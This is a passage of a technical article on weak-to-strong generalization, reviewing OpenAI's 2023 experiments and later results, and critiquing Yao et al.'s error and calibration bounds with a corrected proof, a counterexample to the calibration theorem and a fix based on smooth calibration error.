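# Yao et al.'s bounds on weak-to-strong generalization

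## What did OpenAI find in 2023, and what did Yao et al. set out to explain?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the surprising result that a large pretrained model, trained on the answers of a smaller and less accurate model, often becomes more accurate than the smaller one. Researchers study it because human supervision becomes unreliable when people cannot tell whether a model's work is good. Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Raters could not reliably judge whether the code followed their instructions or was safe to run, and it is unclear how a model trained on such ratings would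 behave.

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they used a weak model in place of the human and a strong model in place of the superhuman one.

### The experiment

The team first took a small pretrained model and trained it further on a particular task, using true labels. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the resulting model is the weak teacher. The teacher then labelled a fresh set of examples, and the team fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels, including the wrong ones, to produce the strong student. They also fine-tuned the same large pretrained model on true labels to produce the strong ceiling, which shows how well the student could have done with good supervision.

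All the models were base models (pretrained only, with no RLHF) from the GPT-4 family, and the compute spent on pretraining them spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were of three types:

- **Natural language processing (NLP).** The team turned 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions with balanced classes, so that guessing scores 50%. The teacher's labels were probabilities, not bare answers.
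- **Chess puzzles.** The model had to produce the best next move. Teacher and student each trained on 50,000 puzzles, and the label was simply the teacher's preferred move.
- **Reward modelling.** Given two replies to a user, the model had to predict which one a human rater preferred. RLHF depends on models of this kind, and the data came from OpenAI's own work on ChatGPT.

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

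PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.6. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its teacher and 1 when it matches the ceiling.

PGR was positive in almost every combination of task, teacher and student, but its size varied widely. On the NLP tasks it stayed above 0.2 even with very weak teachers and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. A GPT-4 student with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could pass 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size, but for a given teacher it fell as the student grew. Results were worst in reward modelling, where PGR was roughly 0.1 and almost never exceeded 0.2. This weakness matters because reward modelling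 is the task closest to how developers actually align models.

### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning pushes the student towards the teacher's label even where the teacher is wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore tried a second term in the training objective, the auxiliary confidence loss, which pulls the student towards its own current answer:

L(f) = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

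Here f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" on input x, f_w(x) is the teacher's, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for predicted probabilities that miss their target. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the student's rounded prediction counts relative to the teacher's prediction.

The two terms amount to a single target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). If α = 0.75 and t = 0.5, and the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 while the student gives it 0.8, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. The new loss therefore moves the student up slightly, whereas plain fine-tuning would move it down towards 0.4.

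A student trained only on its own predictions from the start would learn nothing about the task, so α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The team also reset t for each batch so that exactly half the examples fell above it. This relies on knowing that the classes are balanced, and it is hard to apply to tasks with open-ended answers.

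With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the NLP tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. No method worked in every setting. In chess, a chain of intermediate models helped, with each teaching the next size up. In reward modelling, extra training on the text of the replies, without the human preferences, added 0.1 to 0.2 to PGR.

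### Why the student does not simply copy

Burns and colleagues' informal explanation was that pretraining has already given the large student model most of what the task requires, so the teacher's labels only need to bring it out. But the labels also contain the teacher's mistakes, and training rewards the student for reproducing them. The team pointed out that with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should yield a perfect copy of the teacher and a PGR of zero.

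They found signs of this when the student was much larger than the teacher. The student's accuracy on true labels often rose at first, then started to fall well before the first pass through the data was over. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning the pattern of the teacher's errors rather than memorising repeated examples, as in ordinary overfitting. Stopping at the best moment, as judged by true labels, would have raised PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on the NLP tasks compared with training to the end. This helps diagnose the problem but is not a usable method, because anyone with the true labels does not need the weak teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites similar evidence from large-scale experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated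 the student's advantage.

The OpenAI team also measured how often the student agreed with its teacher. A student that was always right would agree exactly as often as the teacher was right. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, so the students must have been repeating some of the teacher's errors. Larger students repeated fewer of these errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit whatever labels they received. The team tentatively suggests that pretrained models have trouble fitting one another's mistakes, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

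It is unclear how far this protection extends. The forum post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that a student must be much stronger than its teacher to reproduce the teacher exactly, but that students will eventually be strong enough, and the benefit should then disappear. When asked about the method, one of the 2023 researchers told the post's author that they had not been working on it because it sometimes fails.

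Burns and colleagues acknowledged two ways their setup may make the method look better than it is. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a human supervisor's errors may be much easier to copy than a small model's. Second, the pretraining data probably contained human-level answers to many of the test tasks, at least indirectly, whereas nobody has written down superhuman answers for a model to learn from. To begin addressing the second problem, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models pretrained on unlabeled images, and the students still did far better than AlexNet.

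### Results from 2026

Experiments on newer models have closed much more of the gap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, paired a teacher of half a billion parameters with a student of four billion, both from the open-weight Qwen series. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 within five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But the agents could submit predictions and get back a PGR score as often as they liked, so the search relied on true labels, which would be missing when people supervise models more capable than themselves. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods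 on Claude Sonnet 4 with production infrastructure, it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, discarded doubtful labels instead. They trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activations whether each of its labels was correct, then trained the student only on the labels with the highest scores. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student, average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks was 87.1%, compared with 87.0% for training on true labels. Training on all the teacher's labels already gave 86.0%.

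These figures also show a weakness in PGR. The teacher scored 52.6%, but the student scored 79.4% before any fine-tuning. The 2023 formula would give that student a PGR of 0.78, even though it had learned nothing from its teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring recovery from the student's score before fine-tuning, so their percentages are not comparable with PGR. Burns and colleagues had seen a similar problem in chess, where students of very weak teachers sometimes did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

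### The paper by Yao and colleagues

Fine-tuning trains the student to disagree less with its teacher, yet a student that never disagrees with its teacher cannot outperform it. Wei Yao, Wenkai Yang, Yankai Lin and Yong Liu of Renmin University of China and Ziqiao Wang of Tongji University tried to analyze this tension mathematically in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

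Yao et al. asked how well a strong model (the student) can possibly do after training on a weak model's (the teacher's) labels, and what such training affects besides accuracy. They answered the first question with bounds that relate the student's error to the teacher's error and the disagreement between the two models. They addressed the second with similar bounds on calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. They also gave conditions under which the student must beat its teacher.

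The paper has three versions on the preprint server arXiv, dated 3 February, 1 March and 4 June 2025. The last has a new title, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization: Generalization and Calibration*, and a sixth author, Gengze Xu. Yao and colleagues presented the work under its original title as a poster at a workshop on self-improving models at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

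Their notation covers the models of the 2023 experiment and adds the truth that all of them aim at:

- F* is the true labelling function, which gives the correct probability of each class for any input.
- F_w is the weak teacher, fine-tuned on true labels.
- F_sw is the strong student, fine-tuned on the predictions of F_w.
- F_s is the strong ceiling, fine-tuned on true labels.

F_s is the best the large model can do with true labels, and it may still fall short of F*.

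Yao and colleagues split each model into a representation, which pretraining supplies, and a task-specific function on top, which fine-tuning chooses. F_sw and F_s share the same representation and differ only in the labels used to choose the function. The split is a simplification, because fine-tuning in the 2023 experiments could change the whole network, but it places the student's advantage in the pretrained representation, where Burns and colleagues suspected it lay. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of the Pythia and OLMo language models, and found that students began to beat their teachers only after enough pretraining.

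To measure how far apart two models are, the 2025 paper uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same k classes it is

KL(p ‖ q) = p_1 log(p_1/q_1) + … + p_k log(p_k/q_k)

The KL divergence between p and q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q gives zero probability to a class that has positive probability under p, so Yao and colleagues require every model to give every class a probability above zero. Averaging the divergence over all inputs gives the distance between two models, written d(f, g). The student's error is then d(F*, F_sw), the teacher's error is d(F*, F_w), and their disagreement is d(F_w, F_sw). Training minimises the disagreement, which is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities because the two quantities differ only by an amount that doesn't depend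 on the student.

Take a single input with two classes. Let the true probabilities be (0.9, 0.1), the teacher's (0.6, 0.4) and the student's (0.8, 0.2). With natural logarithms, the disagreement is

0.6 × log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.2) = −0.1726 + 0.2773 = 0.1047

Swapping the two models gives d = 0.0915, so d depends on their order and is only loosely a "distance". The teacher's error is 0.226 and the student's is 0.037 by the same formula.

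The student is far better than its teacher on this measure, but both models assign the highest probability to the first class, so their accuracy on this input is the same and the improvement would add nothing to PGR. The 2023 experiments measured accuracy, while the error in the theorems depends on the probabilities the models assign to the classes. A model can improve on one measure without improving on the other.

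## How far can the student's error move from the teacher's?

Two models that make nearly the same predictions must have nearly the same error. Yao and colleagues turn this into an inequality, their Theorem 1:

d(F*, F_w) − C · √d(F_w, F_sw) ≤ d(F*, F_sw) ≤ d(F*, F_w) + C · √d(F_w, F_sw)

The student's error can differ from the teacher's by at most C times the square root of the disagreement between student and teacher. The constant C depends on the probability floor γ, the smallest probability that a model gives to any class on any input. A lower floor makes C larger, so the bound restricts the student's error less.

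The left-hand inequality limits how good the student can be. Yao and colleagues advise developers to choose as accurate a teacher as they can, because the limit starts from the teacher's error. They also note that the student can improve on its teacher by a large amount only if the two disagree by a large amount, but training is designed to reduce that disagreement. They call this a "paradox" and conclude that the training objective itself probably constrains the student's improvement.

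The right-hand inequality implies that if the teacher is accurate and the student ends up close to it, the student cannot be much worse than the teacher. It doesn't guarantee that the student will be any better.

### A gap in the proof

The proof in the version with the paper's original title starts from Donsker and Varadhan's variational formula, which expresses the KL divergence between two distributions through averages of functions. Yao and colleagues use it to show that if teacher and student nearly agree, any function g that assigns a number to each class must have nearly the same average under both:

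|average of g under F_w − average of g under F_sw| ≤ √(2σ² · d(F_w, F_sw))

Here σ is a measure of how widely g can vary. This step is sound. The next step is to pick a g whose average is the error. For a model that gives class j the probability p_j, the paper uses

g(j) = (F*_j / p_j) · log(F*_j / p_j)

Averaging g under the model's own probabilities multiplies each term by p_j, which cancels the p_j in the first fraction and leaves the KL divergence from the truth to the model. But g contains p, so the teacher's error requires a g built from the teacher's probabilities, and the student's error requires one built from the student's. The proof therefore compares the averages of two different functions, whereas the inequality covers a single function averaged under two distributions.

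For example, suppose the first of two classes is certainly correct, and the teacher gives it probability 0.6 while the student gives it 0.8. The teacher's g is 0.851 on the correct class and 0 on the other. Its average under the teacher is 0.6 × 0.851 = 0.511, which equals the teacher's error. Its average under the student is 0.8 × 0.851 = 0.681, but the student's error is 0.223. The inequality limits the difference between the two averages, 0.511 − 0.681 = −0.170. The difference between the errors is 0.511 − 0.223 = 0.288, which is larger in magnitude and has the opposite sign.

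### A proof that works

The theorem is nevertheless true, and a shorter argument proves it:

1. Subtract the teacher's error from the student's. The terms that involve only F* cancel. What remains is the average over inputs of the sum, over classes j, of F*_j · (log F_w,j − log F_sw,j).
2. The slope of log u is 1/u, which is at most 1/γ when u is at least γ. So the difference between two logarithms is at most 1/γ times the difference between the two probabilities. (Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz.)
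3. The weights F*_j add up to 1, so the weighted average of the differences in probability is no larger than the largest single difference. That in turn is at most half the sum of all the differences, a quantity known as the total variation distance, because whatever probability one class gains the others must lose.
4. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2).
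5. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. This turns a statement about single inputs into one about d, which is an average over all inputs.

Putting the steps together gives

|d(F*, F_sw) − d(F*, F_w)| ≤ 1/(γ√2) · √d(F_w, F_sw)

The new bound has the constant C = 1/(γ√2). The paper's constant is C = (√2/γ) · log(1/γ), which is 2 log(1/γ) times as large. With two or more classes, the floor γ cannot exceed 1/2, so that factor is at least 1.39 and the new bound implies the paper's. At γ = 0.2 the constants are 3.54 and 11.4, and at γ = 0.01 they are 71 and 651.

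The repaired argument uses standard tools. Yao and colleagues combine the same slope bound with Pinsker's inequality in a later proof of a different theorem and get the same factor. They also remark that finer techniques would improve their estimate of σ. Another advantage of the repaired argument is that it needs the floor only for the teacher and the student, so the true labelling function may give a class a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

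### What the bound permits

The table shows four possible students of the same teacher, with γ = 0.2. The teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, so its error is 0.511. The last column is the largest change in error, in either direction, that the repaired theorem allows at each student's level of disagreement with the teacher.

| Student's probability for the correct class | Student's error | Change from teacher | Disagreement | Change permitted |
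|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.494 | −0.017 | 0.0002 | 0.05 |
| 0.65 | 0.431 | −0.080 | 0.0054 | 0.26 |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | −0.288 | 0.105 | 1.14 |
| 0.374 | 0.983 | +0.473 | 0.104 | 1.14 |

The first two rows show where the square root comes from. Moving the student from 0.61 to 0.65 puts it five times as far from the teacher, which multiplies the gain by about five and the disagreement by about 26. For small changes, the gain grows like the square root of the disagreement, so no proof could replace the root with something smaller, though a smaller constant may be possible.

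For the student at 0.80, the lower bound is 0.511 − 1.14, or about −0.63, which rules out nothing because an error can't be negative. The upper bound is 1.65, which also rules out nothing. With a floor of 0.2, a student's error is at most 1.61, reached when it gives the correct class a probability of 0.2. At a disagreement of 0.105, the theorem is therefore compatible with every student that meets the floor.

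Most of the slack comes from the second step of the proof. The student's probability differs from the teacher's by 0.2, and dividing by the floor of 0.2 turns a true gain of 0.288 into a permitted gain of 1.0. Pinsker's inequality adds only 0.14. In this example the true distribution puts all its weight on one class, so only that class needs a floor. Both models give it at least 0.6, and using 0.6 in place of 0.2 lowers the permitted gain to 0.38. But this helps only if neither model is ever confidently wrong, which is unlikely for a weak teacher.

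The student at 0.65 is close enough to its teacher that the theorem rules out an error below 0.25. Its actual error is 0.431.

### Is there a paradox?

In the last two rows of the table, the students disagree with their teachers by almost the same amount, yet one student is much better than its teacher and the other is much worse. A student must disagree with its teacher to do either better or worse, but Theorem 1 cannot be used to predict which will happen.

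The necessary disagreement is small. By the inequality, a gain of 0.288 at γ = 0.2 requires a disagreement of at least 0.0066, about a sixteenth of what the student at 0.80 has. At γ = 0.01, the requirement drops to 0.00002. Training could therefore reduce the disagreement a great deal before the theorem ruled out a gain of that size.

Training minimises disagreement only over the functions that the student can represent. If the student cannot reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes, some disagreement remains even after perfect training on unlimited data, and the student may make fewer errors as a result. So I think "paradox" is too strong a word for what the theorem establishes, though the practical worry that training can make a student copy its teacher is real. A sharper connection between disagreement and improvement needs further assumptions about the student or the training. *Weak-to-Strong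 Generalization via Bregman Bias–Variance Decomposition*, for instance, characterises the expected gap in error between student and teacher in terms of their expected disagreement.

### Why the large gains of 2023 are compatible with it

The proof does not use the fact that the student learned from the teacher, is larger, or was pretrained. The inequality holds for any two predictors that satisfy the floor, whichever is stronger. It therefore applies equally to a student that saw only a few thousand examples, one whose training stopped early, and one trained with the 2023 confidence loss. For the same reason, the theorem cannot explain why strong students tend to improve on weak teachers. The teacher's error limits the student's only when the two models nearly agree.

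Even then, the cap applies to KL error, not accuracy. Suppose the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.49 on some group of inputs and the student gives it 0.51. Their disagreement is 0.0008 and their errors are 0.713 and 0.673, so the student is only slightly better by the theorem's measure, but accuracy on these inputs rises from 0% to 100%. Theorem 1 is therefore compatible with the accuracy gains that Burns and colleagues reported.

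### The language-model experiment

Yao and colleagues looked for the predicted trends in reward modelling, the type of task on which the 2023 students had done worst. They used CAI-Harmless, a harmlessness dataset in which each item has a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply. They drew three random sets of 4,000 items. The weak teachers and strong ceilings trained on the true preferences in the first set, the teachers labelled the second for the students to train on, and the third was used for testing.

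The experiments used two families of small language models, GPT-2 (Base, Medium, Large and XL) and Pythia (70 million, 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters). A linear layer on top of each model scored each reply. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, converted the difference between the two replies' scores into a probability that the preferred reply was better. A prediction counted as correct if this probability was above 0.5. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for one epoch, or pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

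For a given student, accuracy rose with the size of the teacher. This is consistent with Theorem 1, as Yao and colleagues say, but the evidence is weak. A more accurate teacher lowers both ends of the range in which the student's error must lie, but the error could still fall anywhere in that range. Almost any account of learning would also predict that better labels help.

The more interesting comparison was between students trained for one epoch and for three. In each family, the smallest model taught the three larger ones. The teachers, trained on true labels, had accuracies of 92.45% (Pythia-70M) and 90.95% (GPT-2-Base). With three epochs, the students' accuracy fell towards their teacher's in both families, and their calibration error also moved towards the teacher's. The accuracy of GPT-2-XL, the largest student in its family, fell below its teacher's.

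Yao and colleagues attribute this last result to GPT-2-XL's expressive power, which let it overfit the weak labels. Imitation alone cannot explain the result, because a perfect copy of GPT-2-Base would have scored 90.95%. The student also trained on the same 4,000 items for three epochs, so it may have memorised individual labels. If so, its disagreement with the teacher would shrink on the training items but could grow on new ones, and Theorem 1 concerns the average over all inputs. The 2023 students had begun to decline before they saw any example twice. Training for one epoch on 12,000 different items would have helped separate the two effects.

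Later work suggests that this kind of overfitting is at least partly avoidable. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes a training framework that significantly raised PGR over plain weak-to-strong training on two mathematical benchmarks with three series of language models, and some models recovered the entire gap.

The accuracy differences in the CAI-Harmless experiment are also fairly small. A student of Pythia-70M could gain at most 7.55 points. With 4,000 test items, an accuracy of around 92% has a standard error of about 0.4 points.

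The experiment does not test the inequality. The plots show accuracy and calibration error, but neither the KL errors nor the disagreement between student and teacher, so readers cannot tell how tight the bound is or what constant would have sufficed. Measuring these quantities would probably have shown that the bound is very loose. If a model scores one reply 5 points above the other, the sigmoid gives the less favoured reply a probability of 0.0067. A single prediction like that sets the floor for the whole dataset and makes C greater than 100, even with the repaired proof. At that floor, no error can exceed 5.0 when the true preference is certain, but the bound would allow the error to change by more than 5.0 whenever the disagreement is above about 0.002.

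## Does the student inherit the teacher's calibration?

When a calibrated model gives cases a 70% probability, about 70% of them turn out as predicted. People who cannot check all of a model's answers need calibration to know how far to trust its confidence. Yao and colleagues therefore asked whether a student trained on a weak teacher's probabilities also inherits the teacher's calibration. Their Theorem 2 gives an inequality much like the error bound, but its proof contains a mistake and the theorem, unlike the error bound, is false as stated.

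### Measuring calibration

For a yes-or-no question, the expected calibration error (ECE) of a model f is

ECE(f) = average over x of |f(x) − P(y = 1 | f(x))|

Here f(x) is the model's probability of "yes" on input x, and y is 1 if the true answer is "yes". The last term is how often the true answer is "yes" among inputs that receive the same probability as x.

Suppose a spam filter gives 50 emails a spam probability of 0.8, and 35 of them (70%) are spam. It gives another 50 emails a probability of 0.3, and 15 of them (30%) are spam. The gaps between the predicted probability and the actual fraction of spam are 0.1 and 0, each for half of the emails, so ECE is 0.05.

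Yao and colleagues state their theorem for the marginal calibration error (MCE), which computes the same average for each class and adds up the results. The filter's probabilities for "not spam" are 0.2 and 0.7, and the frequencies are 0.3 and 0.7, which contributes another 0.05. Its MCE is therefore 0.10. With two classes, MCE is always twice ECE, and it can never exceed 2. (The abbreviation is ambiguous. Course notes from the University of Washington, for example, use MCE for *maximum* calibration error, which looks at the worst gap and not the average.)

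A calibrated model can be useless. Half of the 100 emails are spam, so a filter that gave every email a spam probability of 0.5 would have an ECE of 0. It would score better than the filter above even though it treats every email the same. A filter that was always certain and always right would also have an ECE of 0.

### What Theorem 2 states

The theorem limits how far the student's MCE can be from the teacher's:

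|MCE(F_sw) − MCE(F_w)| ≤ 2 · √(1 − exp(−d(F_w, F_sw)))

The right-hand side is zero when teacher and student agree completely, and it approaches 2 as their disagreement grows. If the teacher gives a class a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.8, the disagreement is 0.105 and the bound allows MCE to change by at most 0.63. The bound does not contain the probability floor, which made the constant in Theorem 1 so large.

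The theorem concerns only the student's calibration. It does not cap the student's accuracy, since models with the same MCE can range from useless to perfect.

Yao and colleagues infer from the inequality that a student that imitates its teacher closely will end up with a similar calibration error, so they advise developers against combining a poorly calibrated teacher with an overfitted student. They also warn that developers may be unable to minimise both the teacher's calibration error and its disagreement with the student. A larger teacher may be closer to the student, which reduces the disagreement, but earlier research had found that larger models can be worse calibrated.

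### Where the proof goes wrong

The February and March 2025 versions of the paper contain the same definition of MCE, the same theorem and the same proof. The proof has four steps:

1. Write the MCE of a model F as its average distance from the true probabilities, where the distance on input x is the sum over classes of |F_i(x) − F*_i(x)|.
2. By the triangle inequality, the teacher's and the student's distances from the truth differ by at most the average distance between teacher and student.
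3. The distance between teacher and student on one input is twice their total variation distance. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, a standard result, says that the total variation distance is at most √(1 − exp(−KL)).
4. By Jensen's inequality, averaging the KL divergence inside the square root can only make the result larger. This produces d(F_w, F_sw).

The mistake is in the first step. MCE groups all the inputs that receive the same probability and compares that probability with the frequency in the group, whereas F*(x) is the true probability for one input. The group frequency can be very different from F*(x), because a model's overestimates and underestimates cancel out within a group.

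The filter that always answers 0.5 sets the spam probability 0.5 too low on every spam email and 0.5 too high on every legitimate one. These errors cancel completely in the MCE, which is 0, although the filter's distance from the truth is 1 when summed over both classes. In general, MCE is at most the distance from the truth. The two are equal only if the model never errs in opposite directions on inputs that receive the same probability.

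In their survey of related work, Yao and colleagues distinguish between definitions of calibration that condition on the data and definitions that condition on the model's score. Their MCE conditions on the score, but in the proof they treat it as if it conditioned on the data.

The other steps are correct, but when the models are close, Pinsker's inequality would give a bound of √(2d), about 30% smaller than the roughly 2√d from Bretagnolle–Huber.

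### A counterexample

Theorem 1 is true despite its flawed proof, but here the conclusion itself is false. A small counterexample has two equally likely inputs, A and B, where A certainly belongs to class 1 and B to class 2.

| | Probability of class 1 on A | Probability of class 1 on B | Accuracy | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.50 | chance | 0 |
| Student | 0.51 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.98 |

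The teacher gives class 1 a probability of 0.5 on both inputs, and class 1 is correct on half of them, so the teacher is perfectly calibrated. Class 1 is always correct when the student gives it a probability of 0.51 and never correct when the student gives it 0.49, so the gap between probability and frequency is 0.49 in both cases. Class 2 has the same gap, so the total over the two classes is 0.98.

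The disagreement between the two models is 0.0002, so the theorem allows MCE to change by at most 2 × √(1 − exp(−0.0002)) = 0.028. The actual change is 35 times as large. The lower bound also fails if the models swap roles. The teacher's MCE is then 0.98, so the bound requires the student's to be at least 0.95, but it is 0.

The theorem would still fail with a larger constant. If the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.501 instead of 0.51, its MCE rises to 0.998, while the permitted change falls to 0.0028. The probability floor does not rule out this example, because every probability in it is close to a half.

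The example also fits the paper's definitions of the two models. A teacher whose representation doesn't distinguish A from B will output 0.5 for both after training on true labels. The student is defined as the function in its class that is closest to the teacher. The theorem doesn't restrict that class, so the class may contain only the function in the table.

Here the student is always right even though its teacher does no better than chance, which by the usual standards is weak-to-strong generalization at its best. But the student's calibration error is large because it is severely underconfident, giving its answers a probability of 51% when they are right 100% of the time.

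### What can be saved

The proof is sound from the second step on for the average distance from the true probabilities. In the counterexample, that distance is 1 for the teacher and 0.98 for the student, and the difference of 0.02 is within the permitted 0.028.

This corrected result is a second error bound, and it is often more informative than Theorem 1 because it needs no probability floor. When the teacher gave the correct class a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.8, Theorem 1 with a floor of 0.2 ruled out nothing. The corrected bound shows that the student's distance from the truth is at least 0.17, so the student cannot have given the correct class more than about 0.92. But the bound gives no information about calibration, since the perfectly calibrated teacher in the counterexample is as far from the truth as a coin toss.

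A bound on calibration itself requires a measure that doesn't jump when predictions move slightly. ECE is known to be discontinuous, and the counterexample relies on this. The discontinuity also causes trouble in practice. Researchers usually estimate ECE by sorting predictions into bins and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency of the outcome. With ten equal bins, the student's predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 fall in different bins and the estimated ECE is 0.49, but with fifteen they share a bin and the estimate is 0.

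In *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022), Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran proposed a more stable standard, the average distance from a model's predictions to those of the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. The student in the counterexample is almost calibrated by this standard, because it is within 0.01 of the constant prediction 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated. Błasiok et al. also identified measures, such as the smooth calibration error, that track this distance and that researchers can estimate efficiently from data.

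For a two-class problem, the smooth calibration error of f is the largest possible value of

average of w(f(x)) · (y − f(x))

over all functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1. The function w works like a rule for betting against the model: for each stated probability, it sets the direction and size of the bet. No rule makes an average profit against a calibrated model. Without the limit on the slope, the best possible profit would be exactly the ECE. The limit forces the bettor to place similar bets at similar probabilities, such as 0.49 and 0.51.

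Theorem 2 holds for this measure, and the proof is short. Let f and g be the teacher's and the student's probabilities of class 1. For any betting rule w, the profit against the teacher minus the profit against the student is the average of

(w(f) − w(g)) · (y − f) + w(g) · (g − f)

In the first product, the slope limit keeps w(f) − w(g) within |f − g|, and y − f is at most 1 in size. In the second product, w(g) is at most 1 in size. Each product is therefore at most |f − g|, so the two profits differ by at most twice the average of |f − g|. This is true of every betting rule, so it is also true of the largest profits. With two classes, |f − g| is the total variation distance, and the last two steps of the original proof give

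|smCE(F_sw) − smCE(F_w)| ≤ 2 · √(1 − exp(−d(F_w, F_sw)))

where smCE is the smooth calibration error. The right-hand side is the same as in Theorem 2. In the counterexample, smCE is 0 for the teacher and 0.0049 for the student, well within the limit of 0.028.

The repair can hide miscalibration that leads to bad decisions. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) describes a tension between measures that researchers can estimate reliably from finite data and measures that guarantee good decisions. Suppose class 1 in the counterexample is a disease, and a doctor treats every patient whose predicted probability of having it is above 0.6. The student never gives a probability above 0.51, so the doctor treats nobody, even though the student separates the sick from the healthy perfectly. The doctor could tell from an ECE of 0.49 that the probabilities are misleading,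 but not from a smooth calibration error of 0.0049.

### Calibration in the language-model experiment

Yao and colleagues also measured ECE in their reward-modelling experiment with the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Larger students tended to have a higher ECE. As the teacher grew, the student's ECE first fell and then rose. The plotted values lie roughly between 0.04 and 0.12.

Training for three epochs, which had lowered the students' accuracy, also lowered their ECE towards their teachers' values of 0.049 (Pythia-70M) and 0.042 (GPT-2-Base).

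Yao and colleagues read the U-shape as the trade-off they had predicted between the teacher's calibration and its disagreement with the student. This is possible, but their plots include only three teachers per family, so any U-shape rests on at most three points. Even a correct version of Theorem 2 would not predict the shape, because it gives only a range for the student's calibration error. The range is also wide. Even with Pinsker's inequality, the disagreement would have to be below 0.00125 to guarantee that the student's smooth calibration error was within 0.05 of the teacher's, and 0.05 is more than half the spread in the plots.

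The ECE values may also not measure calibration. Yao and colleagues explain in the main text how they computed accuracy, but not ECE. The model's output is its probability for the preferred reply, which is the right answer for every pair by construction. An ECE computed directly on this output would be the average shortfall from 1, which measures error. To measure calibration, they would have had to shuffle the order of the replies or use the model's confidence in whichever reply it favoured.

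The effect of longer training is the best evidence that students inherit calibration, but it complicates the advice against overfitting. The small teachers were better calibrated than their students, so closer imitation improved the students' calibration but reduced their accuracy. Yao and colleagues warn specifically about overfitting a student to a poorly calibrated teacher, which these runs did not test.

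Underconfidence may explain part of the pattern. Suppose a calibrated teacher is right 92% of the time, and its student copies its average confidence of 92% but is right 96% of the time. The student's ECE is then at least 0.04 because it has outperformed its teacher. With more training, its accuracy falls back towards the teacher's and the gap closes. If so, the higher ECE was a by-product of successful weak-to-strong generalization, as in the counterexample. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Pythia-70M had the lowest ECE in its family, and the comparison included larger models trained on true labels, which had no teacher to imitate. Reporting each student's average confidence next to its accuracy would show whether the students were underconfident or overconfident.

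The advice to choose a well-calibrated teacher is still reasonable when the student will end up close to it, and the smooth version of the theorem supports it. But calibration alone is a poor reason to choose a teacher, since a teacher that always predicts the base rate is perfectly calibrated, yet its labels do not help the student tell one example from another. The experiment cannot show how much the teacher's calibration matters, because the teachers also differed in size and accuracy. A cleaner test would multiply one teacher's score differences by various positive constants before it labels the data. This changes the teacher's confidence but not which reply it prefers, so its accuracy stays the same and any difference in the students' ECE must come from the teacher's confidence.

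## When must the student beat its teacher?

Theorem 1 allows the student to be better or worse than its teacher. To rule out the bad case, a theorem has to assume something about the functions the student can learn. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had already done this for regression, where a model predicts a number and its error is the average squared distance from the truth. They proved that

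student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

where the disagreement is the average squared distance between teacher and student. The student must be the function in its class that is closest to the teacher, and the class must satisfy two conditions:

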